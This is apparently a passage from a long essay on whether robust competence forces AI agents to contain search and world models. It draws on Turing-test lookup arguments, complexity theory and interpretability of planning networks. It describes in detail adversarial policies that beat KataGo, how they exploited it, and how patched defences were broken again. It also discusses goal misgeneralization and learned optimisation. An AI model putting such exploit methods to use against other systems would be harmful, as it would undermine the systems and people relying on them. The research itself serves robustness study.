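Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar case, the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge is an adaptive opponent because each question can depend on the previous answers.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could pass the Turing test by lookup but has, according to Block, "the intelligence of a toaster". Programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side's remarks are all sensible, perhaps modelled on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins exactly as the current one has and types its next line. Adapting doesn't help the judge, because the list already covers every question he could ask.

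For a test of limited length, then, an adaptive opponent doesn't rule out a lookup table. Block also considers the objection that the table would be too big. He supposes that 10¹⁵ twenty-word sentences make sense and that an hour's test takes a hundred sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a definition of intelligence. The size is harder to dismiss when the question is about the internal structure of a system that somebody could build.

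In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Stuart Shieber accepts Block's logic and asks how long a test a lookup table could pass if it had to fit in the physical universe. An interactive proof is a method from computer science in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose Peter claims he can tell two enormous networks apart. Victoria secretly picks one at random, scrambles it so only its pattern of connections remains, and asks him which it was. If he is bluffing, he guesses right half the time, so his chance of surviving twenty rounds is about one in a million. The method fails if Peter can find out Victoria's choices in advance.

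Shieber treats a series of Turing tests in the same way. If a machine gives sensible answers in at least three quarters of k randomly drawn tests, the probability that it could handle fewer than half of *all* possible tests is below e^(−k/16). For a hundred tests this is about 1 in 500, and for a thousand it is about 1 in 10²⁷. Storing answers to half of all possible tests takes space exponential in the length of a test, while the space needed for only the tests that took place is proportional to their number.

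Shieber then sets a very generous limit on storage. Storing one bit in every region of the smallest physically meaningful size, throughout the observable universe, would give about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. A table of that size can't cover conversations in which the judge's side carries more than about 670 bits. At roughly one bit per letter of English, that is about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Even 10¹²⁰⁰ bits of storage would raise the limit only to about 800 words. Shieber later shortened the estimate in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) by taking communication time into account, and put the limit at a few seconds in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015).

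Shieber's argument depends mostly on the judge's freedom to ask anything, and little on his ability to react to the answers. If the judge keeps to a topic that the machine's makers prepared, the conversation looks just as impressive but proves nothing. Shieber compares this to a "cooked demo". Shieber's bounds assume tests drawn independently at random, so the argument concerns average competence under a very broad distribution. He notes that a judge who builds on earlier answers could in theory expose a machine with even less chance of error.

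The argument also doesn't apply to short programs. Block mentions Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines that looks for words such as "father" and replies with a stock question about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, but it rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do. Whether the program passes depends on how much its partner probes, so the judge's ability to react is what matters against narrow heuristics.

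Even a probing opponent can't always tell where the competence comes from. Block imagines a man, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves on to the other. Both grandmasters adapt to everything he does, and he plays well against them without knowing any chess. The structure that produces his moves is in the grandmasters. Even when nobody suspects a trick, people disagree about what passing a test shows. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes continuing disagreement about whether language models have passed the Turing test and what passing would show.

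### Beating KataGo

The best evidence about adaptive opponents comes from the board game Go. Both players see the whole board, so a perfect player could be completely predictable without being exploitable. But nobody can compute perfect play, so every real player has weaknesses an opponent might find.

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search explores possible continuations before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position, so it could predict KataGo's replies in its own search, but it had no access to the network's weights.

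The researchers' first adversary trained with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget and beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. It tricked KataGo into passing when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary with about 14% of KataGo's budget, and it exploited a different weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then capturing it.

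| Positions KataGo explores per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Searching more positions helps KataGo against an opponent that adapts, but not nearly enough. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million takes over an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer.

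The adversary loses to amateurs and gains nothing from exploring more than about 600 positions per move, so it seems to rely on a narrow heuristic for beating one kind of player. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned its strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional unbeatable.

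KataGo can lose to an adaptive opponent even though it has an explicit search and an exact model of the rules. The fault seems to lie in the network's evaluation of positions, which guides the search. In these losses, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The search also models the opponent as choosing moves the way KataGo does. These losses don't refute the agent-structure conjecture, which doesn't claim that structure guarantees competence. But they show how demanding the adaptive reading of "robustly" is, since KataGo would fail it.

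### Patches and new exploits

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the new networks, which explored only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games when the network explored 4,096 positions per move, using a slight variation on the same trick.

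Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. For the first, KataGo's developers kept adding ring positions to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and the defender in turn for nine rounds, and the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board through small local windows, with a transformer. Some people had suspected that the local windows made large rings hard to judge.

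| Defence | Positions explored per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% attacker used an entirely new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. All the others used rings again, with different shapes or different stones inside. These differences are minor to human players, and an amateur can learn to defend against all of them. The final defender in the nine-round experiment easily beat the eight earlier attackers. A separately trained attacker, using less than 5% of the defender's training compute, still won 81% of games against it at 512 positions, but only 4% at 4,096.

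It is therefore easy to defend against a fixed attacker, but not against one who can learn again after the defense is in place. Each patch worked like the one in Flint's example, and each time somebody found another exploit. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original attack as a leading example of how adversaries can trick game-playing programs into blunders.

Tseng and colleagues think the defended networks never learned to represent rings as a general kind of shape, which amateurs do easily. This gives some support to the idea that withstanding an adaptive opponent takes the right internal concepts, not a longer list of cases. The support is indirect, because no program in these experiments passed the test, so nobody could examine the internals of one that had. Tseng and colleagues also suggest defences that update during play, as the attackers update between games.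 Such a defender would need to remember how it lost, which a frozen network can't do.

Each attacker is a narrow specialist. The ability to find new weaknesses lies in the training process that produced the attacker, much as it does in the factory that copies its most successful robots. Someone who examined only the finished attacker would find very little of what made it dangerous.

### Training against an adversary

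An adversary can also choose the environments in which a policy trains. It reacts to the policy between runs but doesn't interfere during them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compared this kind of training with ordinary training on levels drawn from a fixed distribution, in experiments where policies learned to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

The same theory applies here as for the patched policies. Distinguishing levels are those where the true goal and the proxy conflict. If they make up at most a share ε of training, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can come within ε of the best possible average score. Low worst-case regret rules out such a policy, because it keeps average regret low under every distribution, including one made up entirely of distinguishing levels. This guarantee assumes that the policy sees the whole level and that the adversary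 always finds the levels with the highest regret, which real adversaries do only approximately.

The experiments used three maze games. In one, the cheese is usually in the corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. In the third, a mouse collects keys to open chests. Its ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so nearly every key is worth having. Its distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting keys it doesn't need. The share of distinguishing levels in training was zero in some runs and ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 in the others. All the test levels were distinguishing levels.

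Ordinary training needed distinguishing levels to make up about 10% of the training levels to produce the right behaviour in the corner game and the key game, and about 1% in the dish game. The adversaries stored levels on which the policy seemed to have high regret and retrained it on them. The more flexible adversary also created similar levels by making small random changes to stored ones. When it could calculate regret exactly, it produced the right behaviour in all three games at every share above zero, including 1 in 100,000. When distinguishing levels were absent, it succeeded only if its random changes could create them.

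Exact regret is rarely available because it requires knowing the best possible score on each level. The practical version instead used the best score any attempt had achieved on the level. In the key game, levels with few chests rarely produce a high score by luck, so the policy's regret on them seemed small and the adversary chose other levels. As a result, the flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training. The experiments also assumed that the reward was correct in the rare levels, but a designer who never thought of those levels might not ensure this.

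These results support training with adversaries to produce worst-case competence, at least in small mazes. They are much weaker evidence about internal structure. A mouse that heads for the corner and one that heads for the cheese both have to find a way through the same walls, and the adversary changed only their destination. The experiments measured scores and didn't examine how either kind of network found its route.

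## Whether either requirement forces search

A mouse that reaches the cheese in every maze might plan its route, or it might head towards the cheese and turn aside at walls. The theorems about world models can't be used to determine which it does. *General agents contain world models* acknowledges that its main theorem proves only that a policy encodes a model, and doesn't establish that the policy uses the model for planning.

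For example, the tester alone extracts the gate's probability from the lookup table of bets about it, and the table never combines that probability with anything.

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, use the term *agent function* for a system's behaviour and *agent program* for what produces it on a particular machine. The world-model theorems have premises and conclusions about the function, whereas search is something a program does. On any finite set of goals and histories, a lookup table can copy the best planner's behaviour, so a premise about performance alone, whether average or worst-case, can't force search. A proof that an agent searches must also assume a limit on the program, such as Altair's cap on length or a cap on running time.

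### A planner with no stored model

Alex Flint's recipe, in the discussion under Wentworth's post, concerns the other half of the conjecture, the separate world model. It describes an agent that starts with some plan and repeats three steps:

1. Sample a number of candidate models of the world.
2. Score each one by how well it explains the agent's observations.
3. Adjust the plan slightly to do better in each candidate world, in proportion to that candidate's score.

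Suppose a robot has to wait in a corridor where a parcel will drop, and its loss is the square of its distance from the parcel. Given the observations, a drop 2 metres from the door is three times as likely as one at 10 metres. An agent with separate parts works out the probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25, then uses them to calculate the best place to stand, which is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 metres from the door. Flint's agent starts with a plan to stand at the door. In each round it scores both candidates, shifts its plan a tenth of the way to the weighted target and discards the scores. After 50 rounds it plans to stand 3.98 metres from the door, though its memory has never held a full probability distribution over where the parcel will land.

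A reader asked how an agent could use models without having them. Flint replied that for every agent that neatly separates modelling from planning, there is another that entangles the two and reaches the same plan given enough time, so good plans don't require the separation.

The agent keeps its observations and its scoring rule, which together are enough to predict the parcel, so it has a world model in the weak sense the theorems use. It also searches, since it improves a plan step by step. It lacks only the separable model that Wentworth wants.

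Flint's agent needs more computation as a result. If there are 100 candidates and scoring one takes a second, the separated agent needs 100 seconds for scoring. An agent that scores all of them in each of 1,000 rounds needs more than a day. Flint thought the interesting result would be a proof that the most computationally efficient version has to separate modelling from planning. He wasn't confident that this was true, and suspected that an explicit model with an explicit search is just one way to organise information for action. Another commenter suggested that a powerful optimiser might translate its problem into a quite different one and search there, in which case the search would not run on a model of the world.

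Flint's idea could be stated using Russell and Subramanian's definitions. They call a program *bounded-optimal* if it does as well as any program can on a given machine. They also define a looser, asymptotic version with a worst-case and an average standard. A program meets the worst-case standard if, in all sufficiently complex environments, its worst result on a machine faster by some constant factor is at least as good as any rival's worst result on the original machine. The average standard compares expected results instead. An entangled agent that is always ten times slower than a separated one would still pass both, so a proof along Flint's lines has to show that the slowdown grows as the world gets more complex.

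The best program in Russell and Subramanian's example shows no sign of a planner. A machine sorts letters by postcode. The next letter arrives at an unpredictable time, and the current one must leave before then. The best program runs a quick, inaccurate recogniser and then slower, better ones, and uses the best answer available when time runs out. At about six letters a minute, it did about 7% better than the best single recogniser. But Russell and Subramanian considered only programs made of such sequences, and sorting a letter takes one decision, so the result is only weak evidence about tasks that need a long plan.

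### Solving every Sokoban level

The case for computation at run time is much stronger for a harder task such as Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked squares. The keeper can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck for good.

1. The environment class contains Sokoban levels of every size, and the policy has low regret on all of them.
2. Deciding whether a level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, as Joseph Culberson proved in 1997.
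3. P is not equal to PSPACE.
4. No table of manageable size holds the answers.

P is, roughly, the set of problems that a program can solve fast, meaning in time bounded by some polynomial in the size of the input. PSPACE is the set that a program can solve with memory bounded in the same way. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to PSPACE and a fast program can translate every other PSPACE problem into it. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so a fast way to settle every Sokoban level would give a fast way to solve every problem in PSPACE.

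These premises don't directly yield a conclusion about policies, because some levels have solutions of exponential length, and a policy might compute very little per move and still take exponential time to finish them. A variant with two rooms avoids this problem. Each room contains a level, exactly one of the levels has a solution, and the robot must choose a room with its first move, after which the door locks. For any level A, a polynomial-time program can construct a level B that is solvable exactly when A is not, because PSPACE is closed under complement. A deterministic policy with regret below 1 in every such pair has to pick the solvable room every time, and if it does so in polynomial time, P equals PSPACE.

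A randomised policy can get a regret of one half by tossing a coin. If its regret is always at most 0.4, it picks the right room at least 60% of the time, and a tester who queries it repeatedly and takes the majority answer again has a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. The robot in the earlier example of two identical doors failed because it lacked information. Here the policy can see both levels completely, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation.

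Nobody has proved the third premise, that P differs from PSPACE. The relationship between the two classes is one of the central questions of complexity theory, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). A proof that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, would also prove the premise, because NP lies between P and PSPACE. On 3 December 2026 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P versus NP was still open and that he didn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Separating P from PSPACE could be easier, but his *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), also in Computational Complexity, explains that even a major advance of November 2026, a proof about circuits that only add and multiply, doesn't supply a technique for separating traditional classes like these.

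Williams (2025) made some progress on the memory side by showing, in *Simulating Time in Square-Root Space*, that any computation of t steps on a standard model of a computer can be done with memory at most proportional to √(t log t). If this bound could be lowered to t^ε for every ε > 0, it would follow that P is not PSPACE, which most specialists already believe. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence that P differs from NP at 96%, and anyone who agrees should be at least as confident that P differs from PSPACE.

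The fourth premise needs its own assumption. On a ten-by-ten board with a wall round the edge, each of the 64 inner squares can be wall, floor, target, box or box on a target. Even without counting the keeper's position, that allows about 5 × 10⁴⁴ arrangements, too many to store in a plain table. But a designer could train a separate network for each board size, doing the heavy computation in advance and storing the results in compressed form. Ruling this out requires assuming that some PSPACE problems cannot be solved by any family of polynomial-size circuits, which is also unproved and is a stronger claim than P ≠ PSPACE.

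These results concern how the required computation grows with board size, so they set no limit for a policy that is only given ten-by-ten boards. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that P ≠ NP could be true even if programs work well on the cases people care about.

A result from October 2026 illustrates how far growth rates can be from practice. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that deciding whether certain logical formulas with n variables can be true takes time of at least 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm takes time

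2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

apart from a polynomial factor, and that it gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the cleverness to begin.

### Heavy computation that never proposes a plan

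If all four premises hold, a policy that handles every level must do a lot of computation when given a level. This rules out recall, but it doesn't establish that the policy uses a model to search over plans.

Suppose a robot has to visit every room of a building exactly once and return to where it started. Such a tour is a *Hamiltonian cycle*, and deciding whether a building has one is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The obvious approach is to try partial tours and back up at dead ends. A method that Richard Karp described in 1982 uses only arithmetic. With n rooms, it counts all walks of n steps that start and end at the first room, including those that repeat rooms. It then repeats the count with each possible set of other rooms closed, subtracting the result if an odd number of rooms are closed and adding it if an even number are.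 Every walk that misses a room cancels out, which leaves only the tours.

For four rooms joined in a square, the counts are

8 − (2 + 2 + 4) + (1 + 1 + 0) − 0 = 2,

which is the single tour in its two directions. With 20 rooms, there are 524,288 counts to add up. A robot could use this method to act perfectly. Before each move it would calculate, for each corridor, how many ways remain of completing the tour through it, and take one where the number isn't zero. It does an exponential amount of work, yet its memory never contains a candidate tour.

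Whether this counts as search depends on how strictly one defines the word. The whole program takes in a goal and produces the steps of a plan when needed, which comes close to the definition used here. It lacks the part Wentworth described, which receives a goal, consults a model and returns a plan. The complexity argument supports at most a loose definition of search.

In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow points out that a polynomial-time algorithm need not do any searching, and its steps need not reflect the meaning of the problem. His example is a made-up test for whether a network contains a group of k members who are all linked to each other. The test takes the network's eigenvalues, a list of numbers calculated from it, and checks whether two of them at prime-numbered positions differ by more than 1/k. The test doesn't work, but a proof that P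 ≠ NP has to rule out every procedure of this sort. A proof that competence forces search would similarly have to rule out every way of choosing good actions that nobody would recognise as planning.

### Hard in the worst case, easy on average

When competence is required only on average, even heavy computation can be unnecessary. Bollobás, Fenner and Frieze (1987), in *An algorithm for finding Hamilton paths and cycles in random graphs*, studied the tour problem when every possible network of n rooms is equally likely, so that each pair of rooms is joined by a corridor with probability one half. Their method finds a tour, or shows that none exists, in polynomial time on average.

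The method grows a path. When the path reaches a room whose corridors all lead to rooms already on it, the method takes one of those corridors back to some room v and removes the link from v to the next room on the path. That next room becomes the new end, and the method tries to extend the path from there. If repeated attempts fail, it falls back on an exact procedure that takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps for n rooms, or roughly a trillion for thirty rooms. The average number of steps stays low because failures become rare about as fast as the exact procedure's step count grows.

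A policy that only has to pass an average test could leave out the slow procedure and still pass despite a few failures. If the only question is whether a tour exists, the policy could always answer yes. With thirty rooms, the main obstacle to a tour is a room with fewer than two corridors, which occurs in about one network in 600,000.

The path-growing method is a search in the ordinary sense, because it plans a tour of whichever building it receives and revises the plan when it gets stuck. Running time therefore doesn't determine whether a method searches, since this method is fast and Karp's slow one only computes sums.

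### When most cases are as hard as all of them

For some problems, an average test is as demanding as a worst-case test. The standard example is the *permanent*. If a square table records with a 1 or a 0 whether each of n couriers can carry each of n parcels, its permanent is the number of ways to give each courier a different parcel they can carry. In general, the permanent is the sum of the products from every way of picking one entry from each row and column.

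Richard Lipton showed in 1991 that a program which computes the permanent correctly for most tables can be turned into one that is correct for all of them. The entries have to come from a finite field, such as the whole numbers 0 to p − 1 with arithmetic modulo a prime p larger than n + 1. The conversion for a particular table A works as follows:

1. Choose a table R completely at random.
2. Ask the program for the permanents of A + R, A + 2R and so on up to A + (n + 1)R.
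3. Find the polynomial of degree at most n that passes through these n + 1 answers, and read off its value at zero.

The last step works because the permanent of A + xR is a polynomial in x of degree at most n, and at x = 0 it is the permanent of A. The method runs the program only on tables A + xR with x nonzero. Each of these is uniformly random because R is, so a difficult A can't make the program systematically wrong on them.

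For example, the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has the permanent 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which is 3 modulo 7. If R has rows (2, 1) and (5, 3), the answers to the three questions are 3, 4 and 6 modulo 7. For a polynomial of degree 2, the value at zero is three times the first answer, minus three times the second, plus the third, which gives 9 − 12 + 6 = 3.

Suppose a program is wrong on 1% of ten-by-ten tables. One run queries the program 11 times, so it goes wrong at most 11% of the time. A majority vote over 15 runs takes 165 queries and brings the chance of error on *any* table below one in 10,000. The hard distribution, which Yao's principle doesn't identify, is the uniform one here.

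If computing every permanent takes heavy computation, so does computing most of them, and a policy therefore couldn't pass the average test by handling only the common cases. The amount of computation required has been partly known since November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI proved the conjecture VP ≠ VNP. As Computational Complexity explains, this implies that circuits computing the permanent with only additions and multiplications must grow faster than any polynomial in n. It is still unknown whether ordinary programs, which can use other operations, can compute the permanent in polynomial time.

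The uniform distribution matters here too, because the courier tables contain only ones and zeros while the questions contain numbers up to p − 1. A program could therefore do well on most courier tables without being able to answer the questions. The example also doesn't show that competence forces search, since computing a permanent is arithmetic, not planning.

It's also doubtful that planning problems such as the tour have this property. Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow showed in 1993 that no NP-complete problem has a conversion of Lipton's type, with all its questions fixed in advance, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Luca Trevisan and Salil Vadhan later showed that some PSPACE-complete problems do have one, but they constructed their example for the purpose. A theorist could therefore design a planning task where average competence requires as much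 computation as worst-case competence, but nothing suggests that deliveries or mazes are like that.

### Why varied tasks might favour search

A different argument for search concerns what training tends to produce. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) suggests that training has a limited capacity to shape a network, called optimisation power. Training can use this capacity either to tune responses to particular kinds of task or to build a general search procedure that works out responses at run time.

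Let P be the total capacity, N the number of kinds of task and x the amount spent on building the search. What remains is shared among the tasks, and the search contributes f(x) to every one. Each task then receives

(P − x)/N + f(x).

Suppose P is 1,000, and devoting 100 of that to search gives f(100) = 10. With five kinds of task, stored heuristics alone give 200 per task, and the mixture gives 180 + 10 = 190. With ten, both give 100. With a hundred, heuristics alone give 10 and the mixture gives 19. In general, the mixture does better when N is larger than x/f(x), so enough variety should favour search however small its contribution is.

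Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with questionable simplifications. The most important is dividing P − x by N, which assumes that tuning for one task doesn't help with any other. Rules like Blockhead's routine or the wall-follower's need hardly any more tuning as the number of tasks grows, so a variety of tasks gives search no advantage over them.

The two requirements also give different effective values of N. If a few tasks make up 98% of what a policy meets, an average score mostly reflects those tasks, so the effective N is small. A worst-case requirement counts every task in full, however rare, which strengthens the argument for search. But a network has to search within its allotted computation at each step, and f(x) may be close to zero if that is too little for search to make progress. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expect that a preference for fast programs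 would favour heuristics worked out in advance. The argument gives a reason to look for search in networks trained on varied tasks, but the only way to establish whether a given network searches is to examine its internal structure.

### Chess without an explicit search

Chess programs have traditionally explored millions of continuations before each move. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how the engine Stockfish would rate each possible move. They used about 15 billion training examples from ten million human games. The network rates every legal move and plays the one it rates highest. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

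The network had more than fifty training examples for every parameter, so it can't have stored them one by one. But Stockfish rated those examples by searching, so the network learned to reproduce the results of searches. Its playing rating, an average over ordinary online games, shows that average competence doesn't require an explicit search at the time of the move. Its playing strength doesn't show whether it looks ahead internally.

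Another chess network does seem to look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's network without the search it normally guides. On puzzles with a forced sequence of moves, they altered the network's activations for the square its own side would move to on the turn after this one. This harmed its choice of the current move unusually badly. A simple probe could also predict that later move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

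The intervention is the stronger evidence, because a probe alone would show only that the information is present in the network. However, the researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, where looking ahead is most likely to be useful. The result doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games, where familiar patterns may be enough.

### Plans inside Sokoban networks

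The clearest case of learned search comes from Sokoban itself. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step. It learned from rewards for solving levels, with no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. The levels came from a standard set of computer-generated ten-by-ten boards with four boxes.

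The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the keeper would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together these predictions form a route on the board. The routes appeared before the network acted on them and changed over successive rounds of internal computation. They grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the network replaced those that turned out badly. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, the network often followed it.

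Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how a network of this type plans. Parts of its internal state store the planned direction for a box at each square. The connections between these parts encode how each push changes a box's position, which is part of a model of the game. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so an alternative can replace them.

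This is search by the definition used here, and it uses some knowledge of how the world responds. It is less tidy than Wentworth's picture because the same connections both model the moves and extend the plan. In this respect the network is more like Flint's entangled agent than a planner that queries a separate model.

The box-pushing network was trained on average reward over a fixed collection of levels. Neither the worst-case requirement nor any theorem about averages forced it to learn search, but varied levels and irreversible mistakes evidently made search worth learning. The taxi networks trained on efficient routes also had varied destinations, but researchers found an internal compass in them. One difference is that a taxi can usually arrive by heading roughly the right way, whereas a roughly correct push often leaves a box stuck.

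An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque et al., 2024), found that such a network often walks in circles at the start of a level. It did this much less when given extra rounds of computation before its first move, so the pacing seems to give it time to compute. Pacing isn't possible in the two-room test, because the robot has to choose with its first move. Unless P equals PSPACE, a network that does a fixed amount of computation per square before moving must choose wrongly for some pair of levels, however long it is trained.
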